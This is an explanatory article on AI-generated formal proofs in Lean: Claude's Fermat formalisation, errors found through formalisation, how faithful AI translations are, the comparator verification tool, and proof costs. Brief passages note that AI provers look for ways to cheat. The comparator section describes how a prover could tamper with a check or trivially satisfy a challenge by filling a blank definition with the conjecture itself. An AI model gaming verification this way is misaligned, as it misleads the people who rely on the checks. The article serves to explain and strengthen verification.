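The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Suppose theorem B uses theorem A. An agent working on B needs only A's statement, and Lean doesn't have to process A's proof again each time B changes. One agent can also work on B while another is still trying to prove A. This is the `sorry` sketch of the 2025 provers scaled up to tens of thousands of lemmas and dozens of agents.

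Every statement has an English description so that agents can find and reuse the results they need. The reasoning also relied on English. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes long passages in which Claude works through the mathematics informally before it relies on a formal statement. Other agents usually checked whether a new statement was true before any attempt to prove it, and they caught several false ones.

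Some of these checks were simple. On the second day, Claude was reviewing a statement that depended on the solutions of

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15

It tested the point x = 5, y = 9, where the left side (81 + 9) and the right side (125 + 25 − 45 − 15) both equal 90.

Some objections changed the plan. On the third day, Claude was relying on a claim that the coefficients of certain infinite series have bounded denominators. After another agent objected, Claude worked out an example in which the denominators are p, p², p³ and so on, agreed that the claim was false, and abandoned that route. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false claim, but without informal review, agents could have spent a long time looking for one. Their informal judgements were still sometimes wrong.

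Claude was a poor judge of how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part of the argument. That afternoon they revised the estimate to days to a week, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening. The number of proved theorems rose from about 2,100 on the second day to over 10,000 on the sixth, and the agents proved the main theorem on 17 August. The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems they proved.

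### What people contributed

According to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally offered encouragement and set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The human contribution before the run was much larger. Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of the proof. It built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two existing formalisation projects, one of them Buzzard's. In his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that Claude's main argument covers only exponents of at least 17. For smaller exponents, the proof can rely on an earlier formalisation by Alex Best and colleagues, which handles every odd prime below 37.

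Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and it passed. Anthropic also used a second independent checker. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and its final statement matches the one already in Mathlib. Because Fermat's Last Theorem is so easy to state, these checks leave little doubt about what Claude proved.

The result has about 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile on a 96-core machine. Buzzard estimates that the literature behind it runs to thousands of pages. Without generated boilerplate, the code is 10.5 million lines long. Even if the literature were 5,000 pages, that would be about 2,100 lines per page, perhaps 40 or 50 times the length of the original text. In 2020, Polu and Sutskever put the usual ratio for Lean at one to three times the original length. Some of the extra length comes from background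 that the papers take for granted, but machine-written Lean is also wordy. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

Buzzard thinks the formalisation tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" about the theorem, since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. Its value is in showing what agents can do. If they can translate thousands of pages in eleven days, they can probably translate a new paper soon after it appears, and reveal where it relies on results that experts accept but nobody has written down. His own project continues because he also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof, neither of which Claude's run did.

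Smaller groups can use the same method. Anthropic researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

### A faulty step in the classification of finite simple groups

Claude's translation of Fermat's Last Theorem apparently revealed no important mistake in the human proof. However, a formalisation by Axiom revealed one in a published argument, in a part of algebra where errors are especially hard to rule out.

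A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists every finite simple group. Its original proof spans thousands of pages by many authors, and few people have ever understood all of it.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key result in the classification, uses the internal structure of a subgroup to work out which family the whole simple group belongs to. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* reports that the company's engineers were formalising a published proof of this theorem when they found counterexamples to a claim the proof used. Other proofs of the theorem are valid, so the classification was not affected. Axiom's mathematicians developed a different argument, based on Ronald Solomon's 1976 work, and used AxiomProver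 to formalise the version for simple groups.

The error had remained in print even though specialists had good reason to study the proof closely. An English-language system trained on the literature could easily repeat such a claim, and a model judge trained on the same literature might accept it. Formalising the proof in Lean exposed the error because somebody had to prove the claim before using it.

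Other parts of the classification have appeared on Lean Eval. By June, Seed Prover had proved Burnside's theorem, which implies that the number of elements in a simple group is either prime or has at least three different prime factors. It had also proved the Brauer–Fowler theorem, which limits the size of a simple group based on how many of its elements commute with a chosen element of order 2. By November, AxiomProver had proved the Gorenstein–Walter theorem, which identifies all the simple groups in which a certain subgroup has the same structure as the symmetries of a regular polygon.

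Brauer and Fowler's proof is a few pages long, while Gorenstein and Walter's original proof filled three long journal articles. Going from formalising the first theorem to formalising the second in under six months is a better indication of progress than the number of problems solved.

### English first, Lean first, or both at once

The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification came decades after the human proofs. For new theorems, the order varies between companies and sometimes between papers from the same company.

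OpenAI seems mostly to write the proof in prose and formalise it afterwards. In late July it announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and said there had been no progress on the main result for each in at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that OpenAI released a repository of Lean formalisations with the solutions, but didn't mention how many other problems its model had tried without success.

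On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of proofs from the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem the month before. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and would add others "as we obtain them". OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, so Willison's objection does not apply to the new collection.

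The phrase about adding others is good evidence that, for at least some of the papers, a complete English argument existed before any complete Lean proof. If the model had built every proof in Lean, the company would have had the formal versions from the start. The announcement gives no count of the formalised papers and no dates for the Lean files, so it doesn't show how large the backlog was or how quickly it shrank.

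Anthropic says that many of Claude's recent results were "formalized in parallel with their proofs". Claude appears to use unfinished Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it might run a numerical simulation to see whether a conjecture is plausible. A formal proof of one lemma can show that a plan is worth pursuing while most of the argument is still in English. When a successful proof depends on both formal and informal work, it makes little sense to ask which came first or to subtract a formal success rate from an informal one.

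In one of several projects Axiom published in the autumn, the company asked AxiomProver to formalise and improve a result by Lech Mazur on the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. AxiomProver found a sharper version by itself, with an explicit lower bound for the proportion, and formalised the main result.

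Another paper, on polynomials in three variables, came from weeks of collaboration between people and AI, and Lean verified its main theorems and essential argument. Axiom worked on a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which is that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. In October, a month before AI helped prove the hypothesis itself, Axiom showed that the zeros of a class of similar functions stay out of a band of width 1/32 at the edge of the region where they could lie. Axiom credits its mathematicians with the proof and AxiomProver with the formal version.

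The Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used that theorem the next day to prove a major step towards a conjecture of Emil Artin about prime numbers. When mathematicians build on a result so quickly, a formal proof that arrives months later is much less useful, because an error could already have spread to several papers.

A result described as "formalised" can also depend on work that has not been checked in Lean. Axiom's three listed papers from September all depend on published results that the company did not formalise. In one of them, on the number of swaps needed to shuffle a deck of cards, AxiomProver verified the new theorem "assuming existing literature", so readers still have to trust that literature. For the paper on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, by contrast, trusting the literature would have meant accepting a false claim.

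Axiom's summaries of its six October papers mention no such conditions. If the papers have none, the company went from checking only the new part of an argument to checking everything it relies on in about a month. That can involve a lot of work, as in the Fermat project, where most of the 29,511 theorems formalise background that a number theorist would cite.

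## What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

The collection of AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Some readers assumed that the code made those papers certainly correct. Others dismissed it because Lean has had bugs and AI systems look for ways to cheat. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard argues that the truth lies in between, and that readers need to ask four questions before they trust AI-written Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, in which the people behind a website put the same questions to their own Lean files, lists them in short:

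1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the text?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had answered all four by mid-November.

### A false Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's first example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With the letters changed, it amounts to this:

```lean
import Mathlib

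def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

Lean compiles the statement that if k is at least 3, then xᵏ + yᵏ never equals zᵏ for any natural numbers x, y and z. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version must require x, y and z to be nonzero.

The kernel would catch this mistake indirectly, because it would never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone means to exclude zero with the condition 0 < x but types x < 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem no longer covers any cases and has a one-line proof. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, since the statement is true.

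### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean can check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, because it uses only powers, addition and whole numbers. Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Volunteers have proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, for the Formal Conjectures collection. According to Buzzard, it relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, and an error in a definition in that code could change the statement's meaning.

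Axiom has since announced a formal proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines (2%) contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Checking these definitions is much less work than reading all the imported code, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

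He considers Axiom's proof itself to be by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning works for one kind of mistake. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a list that includes too much. If the conditions for one family accidentally admitted every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. Its proof would probably be suspiciously short, but someone would still have to examine it to notice.

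### Lean code for a different theorem

In some cases the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but which isn't the conjecture, and OpenAI never said it was. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete.

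People can overstate their own results too. Artificial Wasteland reviewed the 26 Lean files on its site and found 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved, even though every file had passed checks by six kernels.

Model judges don't yet seem reliable enough to find these mismatches. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a project in which Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. One member of the Lean community later could not find a single accurate formalisation in a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Another found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly the parts already in Mathlib. These were informal inspections of individual books, so they don't give an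 error rate for the whole project. Ordinary prover benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem because, as Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation*, these benchmarks supply the formal statement.

Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in the shared library Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. The later theorems would still be proved, but if the mistake were in a definition, they would be about the wrong object. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but oppose calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a poor one would at best waste resources and would more likely "do lasting damage".

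### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may follow a different argument from the English one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone told only that "the proof" had passed Lean would wrongly conclude that the English version was sound.

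They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI published a 166-page English paper and a Lean proof that solutions can blow up in finite time. One step of the paper starts with a function F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and finds a function φ whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by those of F up to order m + 4, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

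The extra derivative comes from the way the two proofs add up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves. If F has s bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|⁻ˢ. Finding φ can multiply that wave by up to about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by a further |k|ᵐ. With s = m + 4, the wave's contribution is at most about

|k|ᵐ × |k| × |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ = |k|⁻³

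In two dimensions there are roughly r frequencies of size r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. The English estimate therefore looks correct. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than necessary and gets |k|⁻⁴, whose sum is also finite. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because F has derivatives of every order and the rest of the Lean proof works with the weaker bound.

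The paper and the Lean proof differ more in the argument that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. The paper uses a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms to bound a term involving pressure. The Lean proof establishes a different bound without that theorem, so it relies less on outside literature in this step than the paper does.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the blow-up theorem, and that proof remains valid however much the English paper differs from the code. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they point out that the code doesn't verify its intermediate results. This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, because the Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues cite establishes only the five-derivative version.

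People also change arguments when they write them in Lean. In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) describes a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres. The team replaced one technical part with a more direct argument. Lee treats this change as a benefit, though it would count as a mistranslation if the formal proof had to follow the original strictly.

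Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, goes much further than Bastounis and colleagues. He says nobody knows whether OpenAI's proof is correct, and that a team of human mathematicians must validate all of its more than 423,500 lines of Lean because a conceptual error in any line would destroy the proof. He misunderstands what the kernel does. A badly chosen definition inside the proof may lead to an odd or useless lemma, but the kernel has still checked every step from there to the final theorem. People need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

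Mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true have reason to care about the English proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief essentially an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that mathematicians build their intuition by challenging each claim until it convinces them, and that a certificate can't do this for them. A reader who builds intuition this way from a faulty English proof could learn a false lemma even though the theorem is true.

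### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Imagine a textbook with an endless list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, then r is undefined and there is nothing to translate.

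The claim that n exists has two layers, "there is" and "for all": there is an n such that, for all x₁ to xₖ, p isn't zero. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, has only one layer, because it asks whether there is a step at which the program stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it in every case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no program could always decide whether n exists, even with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem. They then add more alternating layers to the definition, which produces an endless series of increasingly hard problems. A translator that always produced either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists would have to solve all of them.

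Their smallest example shows how an ordinary translator would go wrong. Let p = x₁ + x₂ − n. The equation p = 0 has a solution for every n, with x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the number the author wants doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. A Lean translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

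The result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text and never declines to answer, a standard no human translator meets either. People can still check a particular statement, just as programmers can still prove that a particular program stops despite Turing's result. A translator can also write the existence of n into the theorem as an assumption: if n is the smallest number with this property, then the equation for r holds. Readers of the formal statement would then see what the textbook had assumed. Most textbook statements don't depend on undecidable questions, so the failures in Meta's textbooks are a better reason to doubt current translators than the theorem is.

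### Compilers, axioms and second kernels

Buzzard's other three questions can mostly be answered by running software, though this can be hard for a large project. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because unreviewed AI code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic then lent him a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory.

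The result of a check can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of the 26 files that Artificial Wasteland reviewed no longer compiled under the latest release. Eight theorems in the other files now depended on an additional axiom, `Classical.choice`, because the new release used a different proof of a basic fact about equality. This was harmless, since `Classical.choice` is one of Lean's three standard axioms, but a claim that a proof is "checked in Lean" should name the version.

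Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs, errors that could let it accept an invalid proof, and its developers have fixed them. Users can recheck a proof with other kernels to reduce the risk from any bugs that remain. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them on a project.

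Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under close human supervision. It also wrote a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but not in the compiler that turns the code into a running program. A second version, written in Rust, covers most of that risk, because two unrelated compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. The argument is somewhat circular, since the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a bug in the official kernel would matter here only if that proof happened to depend on it.

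Rechecking is fast for most projects. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. De Moura says the current method won't scale to the largest proposed libraries, which would have over a billion lines.

### How comparator works

A second kernel doesn't help if the prover has changed the theorem. Comparator, which the Lean FRO (the organisation that develops Lean) built for competitions, guards against this. Its documentation, *Comparator*, describes the procedure:

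1. Somebody trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the formal statement, usually with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover submits a solution file that repeats the statement and proves it.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, so that the submitted code can't tamper with the check.
3. It verifies that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files.
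4. It verifies that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again and, if the user wants, through a second kernel called nanoda.

The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, at least one of the kernels is correct, and the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy. If the challenge contains the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, comparator will check every proof against that version.

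Challenges that leave a definition for the prover to fill in are easier to cheat. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It leaves a blank for the answer and asks for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever goes in the blank. The author expects "true" or "false", but a prover can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and comparator accepts it. The documentation therefore says that another reviewer must always check such solutions.

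*Lean Eval* requires both kernels to accept every submission. Its problem about the Jacobian of a curve also leaves a definition blank, but it includes theorems that rule out almost any fake definition.

### Errors in papers without Lean code

Less than 24 hours after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Buzzard, the cause was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had warned in the release notes that some of the results without formal proofs might be wrong.

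Roughly 400 of the papers had no Lean code, and in mid-November Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals among them, less than 1%. The true error rate is probably higher, because specialists can hardly have read 400 research papers closely in five weeks. But it may well be far below the rate for Aletheia, which used a much older model and got 137 of 200 Erdős answers fundamentally wrong.

A sign error in the middle of a Lean proof normally makes the next step fail, so the author finds it before anyone else reads the proof. A sign error in the formal statement can go unnoticed, but only if the altered statement can also be proved. To rule this out, someone has to read the statement and its definitions, which may be one line long or 5,600. To rule out a sign error in a paper written in English, they would have to check every page.

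The 38 or so papers whose Lean code omits the main theorem get only part of this protection. For the paper on Lech's conjecture, Lean has checked Corollary 5.4, but the proof of the conjecture itself still depends on an argument in English, which carries the same risk of a sign error as the papers OpenAI withdrew.

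## What a formal proof costs in compute and time

Lean's kernel can recheck most finished proofs quickly, but writing them takes computing time and money. Developers report this cost in different ways. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) counts output tokens, the text a model writes. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's spending in dollars at list prices. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test on open problems, sets a spending limit for each problem. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds up the tokens from every attempt, including failures, and calculates their cost at a provider's public prices. Other reports give only the number of hours taken.

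### Reported costs from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Work | Form | Reported cost or time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof at the IMO | Lean | Up to three days on a problem | Google DeepMind |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models at the IMO | English | 4.5 hours for three problems | OpenAI; Google DeepMind |
| December 2025 | AxiomProver on the Putnam exam | Lean | 43 to 518 minutes per problem | Axiom Math |
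| February 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems | Lean | A few hundred dollars per problem | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| July 2026 or later | DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 2026 IMO | English | $0.12 for six problems | Cline |
| July 2026 or later | Claude Fable 5 on the 2026 IMO | English | $17.20 for six problems | Cline |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's ten research results | English, with Lean code | Under $2,000 each | Willison |
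| August 2026 | Claude's result on the zeta function | English | 31 million output tokens | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | Six billion output tokens over 11 days | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra on 68 Erdős problems | Formally verified | About $10,000 per solution | *FrontierMath Erdős* |
| November 2026 | EUREKA on PutnamBench | Lean | $0.17 per problem | Ganguly and colleagues |
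| November 2026 | EUREKA on the 2026 IMO | Lean | $2.56 per problem | Ganguly and colleagues |

The first two rows give waiting times for systems a year apart. Three problems in 4.5 hours is 90 minutes each, and three days is 48 times as long. The difference in computation could be much smaller or larger.

### AxiomProver's twelve Putnam proofs

Axiom Math published the time, tokens and proof length for each problem of the 2025 Putnam exam:

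| Problem | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 7 million | 652 |
| A2 | 185 | 6 million | 556 |
| A3 | 165 | 8 million | 1,333 |
| A4 | 107 | 8 million | 960 |
| A5 | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 |
| A6 | 259 | 16 million | 588 |
| B1 | 270 | 7 million | 1,386 |
| B2 | 65 | 2 million | 417 |
| B3 | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 |
| B4 | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 |
| B5 | 354 | 18 million | 1,495 |
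| B6 | 494 | 21 million | 1,019 |

The totals are about 45 hours, 105 million tokens and 11,861 lines. The minutes may include work that ran in parallel.

The length of a proof is a poor predictor of how many tokens it took to produce. A6 has one of the shorter proofs but took 16 million tokens, or about 27,000 per line, because most of the effort went into attempts that don't appear in the final file. B4 took only about 235 tokens per line, which is so far below the other problems that the figure may be wrong or leave out some of the work.

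The token counts in Axiom's list are also hard to convert into money because the list doesn't separate output tokens from cached input, which is text the system has already processed and can reuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens but only $0.20 per million for cached input. At those rates, 105 million tokens could cost anywhere from $21 to $4,200.

### Olympiad problems in English and in Lean

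The 2026 IMO allows a closer comparison because Cline ran general models on the six problems in English, while Ganguly and colleagues ran EUREKA, a public proving service, on Lean versions of them. EUREKA uses an open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without extra training for mathematics, though one of its Olympiad searches also used Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| System | Form | Complete solutions | Cost for all six problems | Cost per complete solution |
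|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | English | 3 | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | English | 5 | $17.20 | $3.44 |
| EUREKA | Lean | 5 | $15.35 | $3.07 |

Five complete solutions cost about the same whether formal or informal, but only because EUREKA's model is much cheaper than Claude Fable 5. With the two DeepSeek models, which are more closely matched, Lean cost about 126 times as much per problem as informal proof but produced two more complete solutions.

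Failed attempts account for most of EUREKA's bill. The median run that ended in an accepted proof cost 23 cents, about 12 times the two cents per problem that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost in English. For cheap models on these problems, a formal proof could therefore cost about 12 to 126 times as much as an English one, depending on how one counts failures. Even that range is rough, because Cline kept the best of several attempts and the 12 cents appears to cover only the best run. The 12 cents also excludes the cost of marking the English proofs, and EUREKA's figure excludes the cost of writing the formal statements.

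The difference in time is smaller. EUREKA took a median of 105 minutes per solved problem, including failed runs, while human contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem.

### The price of an attempt and the price of a result

Most attempts on open problems fail, so the price of one attempt says little about the price of a new theorem. A better measure is

cost per result = average cost per attempt / success rate

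*FrontierMath Erdős* allowed $300 for each of 68 open problems, selected because a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, so each solution cost up to $10,200 when failed attempts are included. Four other models solved none. In additional attempts, two conjectures were solved in only one try out of three, and four of the solutions cost more than $300.

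The figure of a few hundred dollars for AlphaProof Nexus also needs to be corrected for failed attempts. If all 353 Erdős statements had cost $300 each, the nine results would have cost about $11,800 apiece. The real figure is probably different because the published costs are incomplete. *h1* (2026), which compares another Lean agent with AlphaProof Nexus, notes that the costs plotted for Nexus's full agent exclude AlphaProof's own computing. Both studies also report costs only for successful attempts.

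Less ambitious problems can cost much less to prove. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests agents on conjectures about integer sequences, limits spending to $50 per conjecture in its full set and $200 per conjecture in a smaller set. If an agent with the $50 limit matched the 8.9% success rate that Tsoukalas and colleagues had on such conjectures, each new theorem would cost at most about $560 on average.

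Undisclosed failures obscure the cost of informal research too. OpenAI's figure of "under $2,000" per problem applies to the ten problems its model solved, at the token prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company tried five problems for every one it solved, the cost per result would also be up to $10,000. As Willison reports it, the figure doesn't separate the cost of finding a solution from the cost of producing the Lean code that OpenAI released.

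Anthropic reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude proved informally that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. In its first session, the model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 subagents over a day and a half. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at Claude Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million.

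Claude also wrote a Lean version of this proof, but Anthropic gives no token count for it, so the formal and informal versions can't be compared directly. The Fermat proof used about 190 times as many output tokens as the zeta result, but that ratio mostly reflects the amount of mathematics in each project and doesn't measure the formal–informal gap.

### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal text it formalises. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who developed Automath, an early language for computer-checkable proofs.

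For Fermat's Last Theorem, one could compare Claude's 13 million lines of Lean with the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's 1995 paper:

13,000,000 / 129 ≈ 100,000 lines per page

The earlier estimate of 40 or 50, based on 5,000 pages of literature, is much fairer than one based only on Wiles's 129 pages. If a printed page has about 45 lines, the factor for those 129 pages alone is over 2,200, but they rely on decades of earlier papers, and most of Claude's lines formalise that background.

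The 13 million lines also shouldn't all be counted toward one theorem if later projects can reuse them. A project that needs modular forms or Galois representations could import Claude's versions, as Claude imported Mathlib. Anthropic quotes Kevin Buzzard as considering such AI-written code "robust enough to be built upon".

Some of the work will be hard to reuse, however. According to Anthropic, Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, so a project that needs the general versions would have to extend them. The code also contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas local to individual proof files, an average of 18 per main theorem.

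A proof that needs little new background can be far shorter. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised two research papers on Erdős problems. The first, on the irrationality of certain infinite sums, took 8,513 lines. The second paper's result on Problem 1196 took 3,988 lines, and its results on Problems 164 and 1217 took 14,592 together. Even the longest of these is about a thousandth as long as the Fermat proof.

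Missing background explains only part of the extra length. AxiomProver's proof of Putnam problem A5, which needs no advanced theory, is 2,054 lines long. If an informal solution takes 20 lines, the de Bruijn factor is about 100. Axiom (2026) attributes the length to the small cases and bookkeeping that Lean requires, and adds that the file could be shorter because nobody optimised it.

### Estimating the cost of the Fermat proof

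The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the proof's cost at $300,000. This isn't a figure from Anthropic's accounts. It comes from multiplying the six billion output tokens by the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, because Anthropic describes the internal model it used as roughly comparable:

6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000

Anthropic confirms the $50 price. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40, the total would fall to $240,000. At $50, the 29,511 theorems in the final proof cost about $10 each.

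The estimate leaves out input tokens, which can add a lot to the cost when dozens of agents keep rereading files and messages. In EUREKA's successful searches, cached input made up 20% of the cost and the model's reasoning 51%, so all output made up between 51% and 80%. DeepSeek and Anthropic both charge 200 times as much for output as for cached input, so if the Fermat agents read and wrote in similar proportions, the full bill at Fable 5.2 prices would be between about $300,000 and $470,000.

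Anthropic's own costs were probably lower, since list prices normally include a profit. But the six billion tokens seem to cover only the successful run, and the estimate excludes staff and the machines that compiled the code. Xena reports that Buzzard received £1 million for his five-year project and raises the question of whether Anthropic spent more. At list prices, the tokens alone probably cost less than £1 million. Buzzard's budget, however, also covers contributions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof.

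### Ideas, Lean code, libraries and compiling

A formal proof's cost has four main parts, and their shares vary greatly between projects.

Finding the idea can take most of the effort on an open problem. In the successful session on the zeta function, two of Claude's 60 subagents developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. This work would be needed whether the final proof was in English or Lean. The main ideas for Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, were already in print.

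Ganguly and colleagues have the model's full reasoning text for exam problems, so they can show roughly when the thinking happens. On mathematics problems, 59% of the reasoning comes in the first third of a run. Reasoning accounts for about half the cost, so this early reasoning uses roughly 30% of the money. Some of it is probably about how to express the argument in Lean, so the share spent on mathematical ideas may be smaller.

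After that, the model mostly writes Lean, tests small changes and reads the results. Each step adds to its input, which on long mathematics runs grows from about 45,000 tokens to 440,000 by the 115th turn. The cost per turn only triples, because most of the input is cached. If cached input cost ten times as much, EUREKA's average cost on PutnamBench would rise from $0.17 to $0.45, so the low price of Lean proofs depends partly on how providers charge for repeated text.

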